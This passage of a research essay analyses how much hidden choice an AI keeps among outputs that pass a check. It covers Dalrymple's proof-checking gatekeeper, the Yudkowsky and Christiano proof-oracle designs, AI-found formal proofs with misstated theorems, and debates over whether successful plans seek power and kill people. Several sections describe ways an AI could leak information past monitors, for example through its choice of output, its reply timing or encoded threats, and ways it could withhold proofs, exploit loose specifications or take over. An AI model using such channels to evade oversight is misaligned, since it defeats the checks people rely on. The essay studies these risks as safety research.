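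Habits that the check doesn't measure may still have effects elsewhere. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, and counted any digit of the right parity as a correct answer. The network had first learned from labels spread evenly over the five correct answers. One version then learned to answer 0 for every even digit, which uses log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of discretion if the starting spread was perfectly even. Another learned to answer 0 or 4 at random, which uses 1.3 bits. A third learned to keep the starting network's proportions among the correct answers, which uses none.

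The further a network moved from its starting distribution on the digits, the worse it became at a separate task, recognizing items of clothing. The third version had the best combination of accuracy on the two tasks. The experiment measured KL divergence in the opposite order, so these bit counts are only illustrative. The network was tiny and the side effect mild, but all three versions would have passed a test of even and odd, which would not have revealed any difference between them.

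### Dalrymple's ladder

One response to worries about an AI's leftover discretion is to reduce it. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the plan for a programme at the British research agency ARIA, proposes surrounding a powerful AI with a gatekeeper. The AI would supply a proof that its output meets a safety specification, and a simple, trusted program would check the proof. A specification for an electricity grid might limit the probability that the controller injures someone. Many controllers could meet it, and the operator couldn't learn from the proof why the AI had picked the one it did.

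A commenter on *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, a LessWrong post from the same year, raised this problem. The commenter thought that to stop an AI from passing on information through its choices, you would need to "limit total bits not accounted for by the gating system". These are the bits of discretion, and a choice among the accepted outputs can carry no more information than the logarithm of their number. Dalrymple replied with a series of methods, starting with the easiest case.

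The easiest case is a problem with a provably unique answer, such as finding the smaller prime factor of a number. The AI has to prove both that its answer is correct and that no other answer is. The accepted set then has one member, so the AI's choice accounts for log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

Some problems have several answers that differ only in form, such as the same list in different orders. The gatekeeper can normalize these answers by converting equivalent ones to the same standard form. For example, sorting a list of ten different items removes the AI's choice of order, which amounts to log₂(10!), or 21.8 bits.

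Normalizing can be difficult. For example, nobody has a convenient standard form for every computer program. Dalrymple's next suggestion is to keep the answer inside the box and let users query it, such as by asking for the next action. The user has to prove that equivalent answers would all give the same response to the query. With the sorting program, a user could submit three numbers and get them back in order. All 5,602 programs would return the same result, so the 12.5 bits that distinguish them would never leave the box. A query about running time would be allowed only if programs with different running times already counted as different.

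None of these methods helps when the accepted answers would behave differently, which Dalrymple expects of most real-world problems. For those he would try to prove an upper limit on the number of behaviourally different answers that satisfy the specification. The logarithm of that number limits the information that can get out. Bits from successive answers add up, so he states the limit as a rate, and he suggested perhaps 2 bits a day would be acceptable.

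Two bits a day is very little, only enough to choose one of four behaviourally different outputs. It adds up to 730 bits a year. A grid controller choosing between just two acceptable settings every half hour would use 48 bits a day, 24 times the allowance. If the hospital plan really contained 40 two-way decisions, it would use 20 days' allowance. Dalrymple offered the figure tentatively and without a derivation. Whether 2 bits is few enough must depend on what the four options are.

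Often there will be too many acceptable behaviours for any such limit, so the last method instead restricts how the AI chooses among them. The AI has to randomize and stay close to the average of all correct behaviour. Dalrymple would use GFlowNets, a type of neural network that learns to sample many good answers in set proportions instead of searching for the single best one. He hopes to prove a limit on the KL divergence between the AI's behaviour and that average. This divergence is very nearly the second term of the decomposition, with the average of correct behaviour in place of p given S.

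A user can't tell from one output whether it was drawn fairly, because a fair draw could have produced any accepted output. This is presumably why Dalrymple wants the random numbers to come from a certified source. *Safeguarded AI* describes such certificates for randomized calculations. A checker confirms that the random numbers match a public source and that the calculation used them correctly. The AI then can't influence the random numbers, but someone still has to define the average, and a biased average would make the choice biased again.

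Training can also push a model towards a fair draw, but only approximately. Kruszewski and colleagues trained a language model to write machine-checked proofs, with p given S as the target. They could adjust how strongly training favoured covering all the correct proofs over being right on the first try. The settings that proved the most theorems in 256 tries were not the ones that proved the most in one try, so greater variety came with lower first-try accuracy.

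A fair draw also has a drawback for the user, because it ignores any preference they didn't write down. In the flight example, a good assistant might notice that one of the 16 acceptable tickets has far more legroom, but a fair draw is no more likely to pick that ticket than any other. The traveller can add legroom to the conditions, which moves some bits from the AI's discretion into the check, but only if they think of it first.

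Another participant in the thread objected to the amount of computation required. Methods that push the leakage towards zero usually take longer the closer they get, by a factor of something like log(1/ε), where ε is the leakage still allowed. The commenter thought leakage might feasibly be kept below about one bit per sentence. But a thousand sentences could still leak about a thousand bits, which is 500 days of Dalrymple's allowance, so the guarantee would rule out leaking a gigabyte but not much smaller amounts.

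The formula supports a less pessimistic conclusion. If computing time grows with log(1/ε), going from a tenth of a bit per sentence to a thousandth only triples it, and a thousand sentences would then leak a single bit. The pessimism would be justified if computing time grew in proportion to 1/ε, since the same improvement would then take a hundred times as long. Dalrymple said he hadn't worked out all the details, and nobody in the exchange estimated the computing time for a real system. Computing time may not be the main obstacle, though. Limiting discretion in ordinary prose requires defining which sentences are correct and which of those are equivalent, and no one has done this for anything as loosely specified as a hospital plan.

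## Machine-checked proofs as outputs with little discretion

Correct outputs are easier to define exactly in mathematics than almost anywhere else. In a formal proof, every step follows from the axioms or earlier steps by explicit rules that a computer can check. A long formal proof is extremely hard to produce by luck. If many bits of selection made an output dangerous, such a proof from a powerful AI would be among the most dangerous things it could write. Yet Yudkowsky, who fears powerful AI more than most people, described a way to use such proofs that he thought might be safe.

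### The provability oracle

The proposal, which he called a Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle, comes at the end of a dialogue. Alice wants to build an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps pointing out ways it could do harm. Alice puts the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon, then adds three layers of simulation, then limits its answers to a few bits. She would use those bits to ask which of two policies is more likely to get the world safely past the dangers of AI. Bob replies that an AI with bad goals could name whichever policy suits it, so they couldn't trust the answer.

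In Alice's last design, people choose a theorem in advance, and the AI writes a proof of it in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard system of axioms sufficient for nearly all of mathematics. The proof goes to a verifier, a program that outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. Thermite then destroys the verifier and the proof. Bob agrees that this might work.

The user sees only a 0 or a 1, so only one bit reaches them. A proof of ten million characters, at 7 bits each, has room for 70 million bits. But every valid proof produces the same 1, and the proof is destroyed, along with whatever distinguished it from the others. All valid proofs are therefore behaviourally equivalent in this arrangement, so the AI has no discretion that matters in choosing among them.

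The AI doesn't fully control even the one bit. If the verifier works, the AI can't get a 1 for a theorem that has no proof. It can only withhold a proof, which turns a 1 into a 0. Alice's question about the two policies also had a one-bit answer, but the AI could have given either answer.

An AI could also send information through the time it takes to reply. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, addressed this in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010) by having the filter accept messages for ten minutes and always report when the ten minutes are up. He also wrote that the user shouldn't read the proof directly, because a valid proof of a famous conjecture could contain an encoded threat. If the user can receive only two answers, they can think through the consequences of both beforehand.

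Christiano then tried to recover the whole proof from one-bit verdicts. The user asks whether the AI can find a proof one binary digit long, then two, and so on until the verdict is yes. Further questions determine the digits one at a time. The result is the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs the AI could find, which should leave the AI no choice over the output. This takes about two questions per digit, and a cleverer version needs about 80 questions for a proof a trillion digits long.

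The scheme is weak because every question gives the AI another chance to withhold a proof. Christiano planned to use a new AI for each question and to destroy any that failed to produce a proof. A reader replied that the AIs might all withhold any proof that didn't help them, and Christiano added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all". The one-bit limit applies to a single question, and the bits add up over a series of questions, as in Dalrymple's proposal.

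### Safe but useless

Bob agrees that the oracle might be safe but calls it useless. When Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, he asks how that is going to save the world. The dialogue is about surviving the arrival of superintelligent AI, and Bob sets a very high standard for usefulness. He wants something on the scale of preventing other AIs from becoming superintelligent.

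Alice says that the oracle could advance mathematics further than people would in two hundred years. Bob accepts that some fields would be decades ahead, but thinks his own would have gained perhaps a month. He works on the mathematics of AI safety at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where researchers almost never know exactly which theorem they need and most of the work is thinking up theorems.

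Alice proposes that the AI also suggest theorems, for example by outlining a design for an AI and proving something about it. This worries Bob again, because the design could contain a trap that the theorem doesn't cover. The verifier confirms only that the theorem follows from the axioms. It doesn't restrict which provable theorem the AI picks, and picking one out of a billion already takes 30 bits. People would also read the theorem and build on it, since otherwise there would be no reason to ask for it.

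*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes Yudkowsky from a debate with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher. Yudkowsky said that if aliens offered a safe superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem in number theory, he would turn to that project at once. He thought a program might find such a proof through sheer breadth of memory and depth of search, without pursuing goals of its own, and that such a program would be much easier to build safely. But nobody knows of a real theorem whose proof would achieve as much.

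The post suggests using a mathematical AI to earn over $100 billion, attack widely used encryption and find security flaws, then using the money and the technology to stop dangerous AI research. A commenter said these are two plans, one to make a lot of money and one to save the world with it. The plan also shows that an output with almost no discretion can be harmful. Somebody else's encryption key fully determines its prime factors, but a thief could still use them, so the danger in that case comes from the question and the person asking it.

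Another reply to Bob, *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle*, includes an image generator that provably never reproduces its training pictures and a proof or disproof of the existence of God. An item closer to Bob's field is settling a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds roughly that different minds studying the same world will arrive at the same concepts. But somebody would have to state that idea precisely before an oracle could help, and Bob said that work takes up most of the time.

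### The proofs of 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the theorem Alice had chosen as her example. He found the proof with an internal version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers with real part 1/2. The zeta function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers.

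Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines in 175,187 files, written in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. If a line averages 30 characters, the proof scores at most 3.6 billion bits relative to random typing, though someone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is true needs just one bit.

The verification was much like Alice's oracle. People had fixed the statement in advance. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how their project added it to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. Two independent tools had confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers, written in different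 programming languages, had accepted the proof. Two of the checkers have themselves been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof.

Using several checkers guards against one of them accepting a false proof because of a bug. In Alice's design, such a bug could make the one bit wrong, but it wouldn't increase the number of bits released.

The checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, in case the Lean files contained malicious code. The precaution makes sense because a user's computer handles an AI's output before the user reads any of it. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes an earlier case, in which Anthropic asked the blogger to look at 13 million lines of AI-generated code proving Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger ran the code in a sandbox, since such code could in theory delete all the files on the machine.

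Unlike Alice's oracle, Alpöge published the proof. He had worked with Claude for about six weeks, so the two had already exchanged far more than one bit. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" in a note quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude is also a general-purpose model, whereas Yudkowsky had hoped for a program that could do mathematics and little else.

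None of this answers Bob's objection. He had already accepted that the oracle could put parts of mathematics decades ahead, and denied only that this would protect the world from dangerous AI. Neither a proof of the Riemann hypothesis nor the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture provides that protection. But both results are strong evidence against treating a high bit count as a sign of danger, because anyone can learn that the Riemann hypothesis is true, or that the Jacobian conjecture is false, without trusting Claude.

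Some theorems might come closer to what Bob wants. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proofs about machines are the only way to guarantee control of a very capable AI. In their proposal, computers would not run a program without a proof that it meets a specification, and DNA synthesis machines would not make anything without a proof of safety. Checking such proofs takes little computation, and one widely used system has a verifier of only 300 lines. People would keep control of the specifications, with help from AI.

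If people write both the program and the specification, and the AI supplies only the proof, the user again needs just one bit. That bit could be valuable if it confirmed, for instance, that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, which Tegmark and Omohundro consider quite easy to specify. Related work is already being done on real software. Lean FRO, which develops Lean, lists a July 2026 report from Microsoft Research on verifying production cryptography in the SymCrypt library.

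"Useless" is therefore too strong a word in computer security. Bob's standard is much harder to meet, because nobody knows how to state formally that a DNA sequence is harmless to people. Tegmark and Omohundro put off the question of how to specify "don't drive humanity extinct" and begin with easier problems. If the AI writes the program or helps with the specification, the user also receives these and the choices the AI made in writing them.

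### What people take from a proof

At a minimum, readers learn from a proof that the theorem is true, and they would learn the same from any other valid proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, this fact alone is very valuable, because mathematicians have proved many results that assume the hypothesis, and they can now drop that assumption without understanding the proof. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that James Maynard, a Fields medalist, noted that no human fully understands the proof yet.

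Mathematicians also want the ideas, and these depend on which proof the AI wrote. The Jacobian counterexample came with hardly any of them. Checking it shows that three points map to the same place, but not why, and the explanation came later. Tao's version, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, starts with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic is the product of three different linear factors, and any one of them can be the linear polynomial, with the product of the other two as the quadratic. So three different inputs give the same output. The rest of the construction reduces this multiplication to three variables while keeping the three-way collision. Tao still has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for one of the steps.

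Someone who rebuilds an argument in this way keeps the idea but discards most of the AI's text, so they are exposed to far fewer of the AI's choices than someone who reads the original. The checker verifies every lemma in a formal proof, but not the comments, the names, or the AI's reasons for taking one route rather than another. Christiano's encoded threat could be hidden in these. Much of a formal proof may also be unnecessary. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, mentions an AI-written proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions that had about 500,000 lines before pruning and 200,000 after.

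An AI can also exert influence through the definitions it writes. A definition is neither true nor false, so there is nothing to prove, and Lean only checks that it is well formed. The company Axiom recently announced an AI-generated formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. According to the Xena blog, just stating the theorem relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. The blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups, the exceptional entries on the list. Suppose one line in a hundred could be written in two ways that differ in meaning, and either would be accepted. The AI would then have 56 bits of discretion over what the theorem means, and anyone who reused the definitions would inherit its choices.

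A new theorem stated in familiar terms leaves an AI much less discretion. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but had proved a related result. Mathematicians already knew that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros satisfy the hypothesis, and Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2%. Claude chose the theorem, as Alice suggested the oracle might, but number theorists already knew what every term in it meant.

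### When the checked statement is the wrong one

A checker compares a proof with a formal statement, but it can't determine whether the statement expresses what people had in mind. Xena gives a two-line attempt at stating Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. Lean accepts this as a statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

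That mistake would be noticed, because no proof of the statement could pass. Mistakes that make a theorem easier are worse. Suppose someone tries to repair the statement by requiring *a* to be greater than zero, but types "less than" instead. No natural number is less than zero, so the theorem covers no cases and is trivially true. Alice's verifier would output 1, and the user would believe that the AI had proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

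In a similar case, González (2025) announced in *MENTA v6* a formal proof that a certain condition is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, verified in Lean without "sorry", the word that marks a missing proof. A reader then pointed out that the zeta function was labeled a stub, or placeholder, in a code comment. A proof about a placeholder can have no gaps and still establish nothing about the real zeta function.

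Sometimes the formal theorem is correct but covers less than the one people associate with it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. By Xena's count, 290 of the results came with Lean code, and in around 38 of those the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Someone who heard only that the paper had been "checked in Lean" would probably assume the code proved the whole conjecture.

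For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities avoided this problem by isolating the statement in a file that imports only Mathlib, whose definitions human experts have checked. This works less well at the edge of what Mathlib covers. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib before anyone can start on a proof.

For the classification of finite simple groups, Xena considers the existence of a proof by far the strongest evidence that the theorem is stated correctly. A proof is good evidence against some errors, such as a definition of one sporadic group that describes a different group by mistake. The real group would then be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and have no proof. But a proof is weak evidence against a definition so loose that extra groups fit it, because that makes the theorem easier to prove.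 An AI that searches for any proof the checker will accept could exploit such a definition without intending to deceive.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization but fear that a badly run effort would more likely than not do lasting damage. Definitions that nobody has read seem an obvious way to cause such damage.

A wrong statement could do much more harm in a proof about safety. Tegmark and Omohundro recall that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. During that time, a proof that nobody could launch a missile without the correct code might have passed every checker.

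## The argument that hard-to-reach goals make plans dangerous

People who see narrowness itself as a warning sign have a good answer to the proofs of 2026. They can agree that a proof is harmless, however many bits went into it, because it changes nothing until someone reads it. A plan is meant to change the world, so they can still think that one capable of bringing about a very unlikely state of the world would probably do terrible things along the way.

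### A random plan that works

Rob Bensinger makes this case in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any kind of science a human mind can do. Bensinger imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans that could be written in some formal language, with short plans more likely than long ones. We know only that the plan would achieve some technological goal far beyond human ability, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation (running a working copy of a human brain on a computer). He thinks that pressing a button to carry out this plan would very probably kill everyone.

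He gives three reasons. Reaching a goal this hard usually takes enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to work if it involves gathering as many resources as possible and eliminating threats, because those steps help with almost any goal. Finally, both steps endanger people, because our bodies, food, water and air are resources, and we might build a rival AI.

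Bensinger locates the danger "in the task itself". The process that draws the plans doesn't hate people or want anything. He claims that the vast majority of such plans, though not all, are deadly. He thinks this seems strange to us because the impressive plans we know come from humans, who share most of their values and ways of thinking with one another.

We can restate the experiment in bits. The base distribution is the length-weighted draw, and the check accepts every plan that would achieve the goal. Bensinger thinks the base rate of danger, which is the chance that a randomly drawn accepted plan would do serious harm, is close to 100%.

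*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), by the LessWrong writer Raemon, adds an explanation for why the share would be so high. It paraphrases a real conversation with John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher. In the dialogue, someone has built an honest, understandable oracle and asks it for a plan to cure cancer. Wentworth's character imagines a list of all possible plans, ranked by how likely they are to work. He says that most don't work, and that most of those that might work involve consequentialism (choosing actions by their outcomes) and acquiring resources. Most ways of doing that are bad for people, he says, because human values take many more bits to specify than consequentialism does.

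A common way to favour short plans is to halve a plan's weight for every extra binary digit. Suppose a ruthless plan takes 1,000 digits to write, and making it respect everything people care about takes another 50. The longer plan then has about a quadrillionth of the ruthless plan's weight.

That gap appears only if a plan has to describe human values to avoid violating them. Many plans avoid violating them because they don't interfere with anything people care about. Instructions for testing a compound on cells in a dish don't have to include a theory of human values, and if such a plan could cure cancer, it might well be shorter than one that starts by acquiring power. The 50 digits matter for plans that already involve reorganizing the world on a large scale.

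The full argument about an AI's plans needs four premises:

1. Few plans achieve the goal.
2. Most plans that achieve it gather resources or remove obstacles in ways that kill people.
3. The plans an AI writes resemble a random draw from the plans that would work.
4. The user's check does not remove the harmful ones.

### Premise 1: few plans succeed

Nobody in these discussions disputes that a working plan for a goal like whole-brain emulation represents many bits of optimization, since almost every long string of instructions accomplishes nothing. But success is just as rare in many harmless tasks, such as factoring a large number, so the rarity of success can't be what makes a task dangerous.

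Richard Ngo made a similar point in a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*. He suggested replacing "cure cancer" throughout the dialogue with other tasks, such as beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company or taking over the galaxy. The argument keeps the same structure for each task. Ngo was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy, but it clearly fails for chess, and he guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis. He asked what makes curing cancer one of the dangerous tasks.

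His guess about the Riemann hypothesis has held up, since no catastrophe followed the computer-checked proof that Alpöge found with Claude in 2026. One commenter gave a good reason to expect this. Whether an AI can do a task safely depends on how hard the task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis and starting a billion-dollar company are both hard, but the proof is isolated, while the company involves the real world at every step.

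Ngo agreed that this made sense, but asked why danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. Another commenter admitted that nobody knows the threshold and offered an example that should be well above it: a company that has to make its money from a real product in an established, highly competitive industry. It seems plausible that an AI that can work out how to outwit its competitors is not far from realizing that it could outwit people in general, but this depends on what the task involves. A chess program also outwits its opponents and succeeds against long odds, but it doesn't pose the same danger.

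### Premise 2: most plans that succeed do harm

Nate Soares, Bensinger's colleague at MIRI, added to Bensinger's three reasons in the same thread. He argued that the world is too unpredictable for anyone to write a complete plan in advance. A plan for a biology research project would need a branch for every possible result of every experiment, and the number of branches would quickly become unmanageable. It is much more practical to write "do some science and digest the actual results". But then the plan contains a reasoner, something that can think about the results as they come in, and whoever carries out the plan has to hope that the reasoner is safe.

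Soares therefore expects one of four outcomes when an oracle is given a really hard request. It finds no plan, it runs out of time and memory, it proposes a plan that includes running a reasoner, or it asks for the latest observations and supplies only the next step. The first two are useless. In the other two, the user relies on a powerful reasoner just as much as they would without an oracle. He wasn't sure that curing cancer is hard enough for this to apply, because an enormous amount of fast trial and error might be enough.

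A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* thought Bensinger's claim about random plans was probably true, but for a reason that made it nearly circular. The shortest working plans would amount to "run this dubious program and do what it says", and the program would start an extremely intelligent AI. The commenter expected that AI to take over the world, though not necessarily to kill everyone, and doubted that such a bizarre collection of short programs can teach us much about real AI. Bensinger replied that this only adds a step to the explanation of how the plan does harm. If most short plans that achieve hard goals kill us, it doesn't matter much to him whether they do so by building an AI first.

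*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) tells a story about how this could happen. A user asks a text-predicting model, which has no goals of its own, for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow. It suggests buying them online. The user asks for a better way, and the model responds with a few lines of code that prompt the model for ideas, prompt it to write a program for each idea, and run all the programs. In one ending, the user runs the code, and it grows into many programs that improve themselves without limit.

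The story shows that a system without goals can recommend something that behaves like an agent with goals, but not that most successful recommendations behave this way. In fact, the model's first answer was short, harmless and likely to work.

Another commenter on Bensinger's post denied that conditioning on success makes deadly plans dominate. A plan to take over the world may have many slightly different versions that all work, because that much power makes success almost certain. But it may also take longer to write, and the draw favours short plans. Suppose a takeover plan has a 99% chance of achieving the goal and a modest plan has a 50% chance, but the takeover plan is 10 bits longer. After conditioning on success, the modest plan is still about 500 times as likely to come up. These invented figures show why the premise doesn't follow from the usefulness of power alone. The commenter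 also suspected that Bensinger was implicitly assuming the AI would maximize its chance of success, when it might instead pick the first plan that seems good enough.

The step from gathering resources to killing everyone is also open to challenge. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, one reader argued that a very powerful AI would gain almost nothing from killing everyone, because even a moderately advanced civilization could make itself practically safe from human interference with less than a trillionth of its resources. Even a tiny preference for or against human survival would then decide whether the AI killed us. But the reader thought a weaker AI might well find killing most people the easiest way to win a conflict.

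This objection is stronger against a prediction about a real AI than against the thought experiment. A plan drawn at random doesn't reflect any preferences, so no tiny preference could save people. A real AI that learned from human writing could easily have such a preference, and whether it does depends on how closely its plans resemble a random draw.

### Premise 3: an AI's plans resemble a random draw

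In a post for MIRI, Bensinger says he thinks current methods are on track to produce systems whose plans are more like randomly sampled ones than like those of a civilization of geniuses like the mathematician John von Neumann, though he concedes in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation. He argues that we feel comfortable with plans because the ones we know are weak or come from human brains, and a powerful AI's plans will be neither weak nor human. Training on human writing doesn't reassure him, because a system can model people without being like them, just as a weather model can predict clouds without being like a cloud.

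The AI researcher Quintin Pope replied on Twitter that this intuition about training was "wildly wrong". Developers train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers in many small steps to reduce its errors. Pope said this is nothing like picking at random from all the networks that would do well on the training data.

The argument continued in the comments on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. Some commenters thought Pope had misread Bensinger, because a random draw can favour some results over others, and Bensinger had said that his draw favours short plans. Pope answered that any training process can fit that description. He said that to reach a conclusion about doom, Bensinger would have to say which plans training favours and how this differs from the way humans learn.

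The commenter dxu asked why it wasn't enough that networks' biases differ from ours, since an arbitrary bias unlike ours is unlikely to produce plans like ours. Pope pointed out that people's brains differ too. Patients with surgically disconnected brain hemispheres don't all develop alien values. Networks also pick up some human tendencies from human data.

Another participant then suggested dropping the random draw and arguing instead that human plans have special features from human biology and culture. The plans of large networks would lack these features, so they would differ from human plans much more than any two people's plans differ from each other. This avoids a doubtful claim about training, but the argument is much weaker, because a plan can be very unlike anything a person would write and still hurt nobody, as the strangest moves of chess programs show.

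Measurements of current models mostly support Pope. On ModeBench, GPT-5.6 Sol kept giving the same one or two correct answers out of hundreds, which is far from a random draw among them. However, those were small programming problems, probably with familiar solutions. There is no familiar plan for inventing whole-brain emulation, so an AI would have to go well beyond its usual habits to find one.

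Alex Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on why AI systems might seek power, criticizes Bensinger's thought experiment in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (2026). He separates two claims that people often confuse. The first, usually called instrumental convergence, is that most goals would give an AI reasons to seek power. The second, which he calls success-conditioned convergence, is that most plans that achieve a hard goal are dangerous. The power-seeking theorems that Thorstad examines in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* are about what agents with a wide variety of goals would do. They therefore give little direct support to Bensinger's thought experiment, which is about plans.

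Turner's main objection is that "most plans" means nothing until someone chooses a distribution over plans, and that this choice is an assumption about the AI's "psychology", by which he means everything that affects which action it computes next. An AI that is averse to lying will settle on different plans from one that hates people, even if both face the same world and the same options.

He thinks that people who locate the danger in the task have a particular kind of planner in mind, and Turner writes it as a formula:

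chosen plan = the plan *p* with the highest probability of success

The world determines how much success an AI would have to give up to be safe, which AI safety researchers call the alignment tax. Suppose the best plan has a 95% chance of working and kills people, while the best harmless plan has a 90% chance. The alignment tax is then 5 percentage points. A planner that follows the formula chooses the plan that kills people, while one that rules out harmful plans still has a 90% chance of success. The danger is entirely in the task only if no harmless plan works at all, and Turner doesn't think Bensinger claims that.

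He does allow a weaker conjecture that training an AI very hard to succeed might by default produce a planner that picks dangerous plans, partly because so many working plans are unsafe. This seems to be the most defensible form of the premise, but it is a prediction about training, which people can test by training systems and examining their plans.

A commenter defended the original claim with an analogy from physics. Two containers of gas are connected by a sliding door, and almost no arrangement of the particles puts more than 55% of them on one side. With only 10,000 particles, the chance is about one in 10²³. This explains why you can't expect to trap 55% of the gas on one side by closing the door, even though a device that tracked every particle and moved the door fast enough could do it. By the same reasoning, "most programs that produce a mind-uploading device also kill humanity"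 could be a good first explanation of why a particular attempt would go badly, even if a safe attempt is possible in principle. The commenter had no strong opinion on whether AI is like the gas, but thought Turner's argument hadn't settled the question.

That is a fair criticism of Turner, because showing that a distribution could be different doesn't show that it will be. But the argument works for gas because someone who closes an ordinary door has no influence on where the particles go. Developers do influence which plans their systems produce, by choosing the training data and rewarding some answers over others. Their methods are crude, and it isn't clear that they will work for plans nobody can evaluate, but they are reason enough not to assume by default that a plan is drawn at random.

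### Does the worry require an agent?

In a Twitter reply to an earlier version of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Ngo objected to Bensinger's whole approach. He wrote that he worries about agents that try to achieve goals: "That's the core thing, and you're calling it a misconception?!" If he is right, a system that only writes plans, without trying to achieve anything through them, could be far less dangerous than the thought experiment suggests.

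In his comments on the Raemon dialogue, Ngo agrees that a very intelligent and very agentic AI would be dangerous at almost any task, but he thinks we can infer little from this about the first AI that can do a particular useful task. Evolution selected humans strongly for acting in the world and much less for abstract thought, so he would be surprised if nobody could build a system that beats us at many intellectual tasks while being much less agentic. He hopes such an AI would be good at science and comparatively bad at taking over the world, so that its plans for a scientific goal would tend to use science.

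Bensinger answers the objection about agents in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023). He had deliberately left "goals" out of the earlier post because he thinks the sequences of actions are themselves dangerous, whatever produces them. When he does use the word, he means only that a system steers towards outcomes. Such a system doesn't need consciousness, a single fixed goal or a model of itself, and its outputs can be text. A defender in the comments on the earlier post agreed, arguing that the nature of most large problems makes resources useful for solving them, so the reason to gather resources doesn't depend on who or what is solving the problem.

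This reply answers the view that a plan is safe if the system that wrote it doesn't want anything. A plan that would release a deadly virus is dangerous even if the system is indifferent to the outcome. But the reply doesn't answer Ngo's question about which plans a less agentic system would write. The usefulness of resources explains why power-seeking plans exist and often succeed, but a system that is bad at seeking power might still rarely write one that works.

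### Premise 4: checking does not remove the harmful plans

In the thought experiment, we know only that the plan works, and someone presses the button without checking it. In practice, a user can read a plan first. Raemon's character in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* imagines an optimistic researcher who intends to do that and throw away any unfriendly plans.

He thinks the researcher may not be able to tell which plans are unfriendly, and that even a careful reader may have to go through a huge number before finding a good one. Wentworth's character thinks people imagine asking for 100 plans and finding that half are pretty reasonable. If only one plan in a million were good, 100 plans would contain a good one about once in 10,000 attempts. The check has to filter out more plans when good ones are rarer. Commenters disagreed about whether going from 7 bits of filtering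 to 33 would make a fundamental difference. Training the oracle to produce only plans that look reasonable might not help either, because it might learn to produce bad plans that look good.

A sceptical commenter on Bensinger's post pointed out that people have carried out many ambitious plans, and none has killed everyone so far. The scientists who built the first nuclear bomb checked beforehand that it would not ignite the atmosphere. The commenter expected a group of humans and slightly superhuman AIs, subject to the usual scientific reviews, to be about as safe as human science in general. An AI that planned and carried out research in an automated laboratory without any review could be dangerous, but only because someone had removed the reviews that make science safe.

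Bensinger answers that people can help carry out a plan without understanding it. If the danger is in the actions, it makes little difference whether the AI takes them itself or recommends them to people who do, so confining the AI like a lion in a cage may not be enough. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, he adds that an AI could manipulate the people who do physical work for it.

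This is a good reason not to rely on a human in the loop who only follows instructions. It does not apply in the same way to a reviewer who understands the plan and can reject it, as in the atmosphere calculation. How far checking can reduce the danger depends on how many harmful plans the check catches and how many harmless ones it lets through. The number of bits needed for success does not determine either.

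### Rare success and common harm

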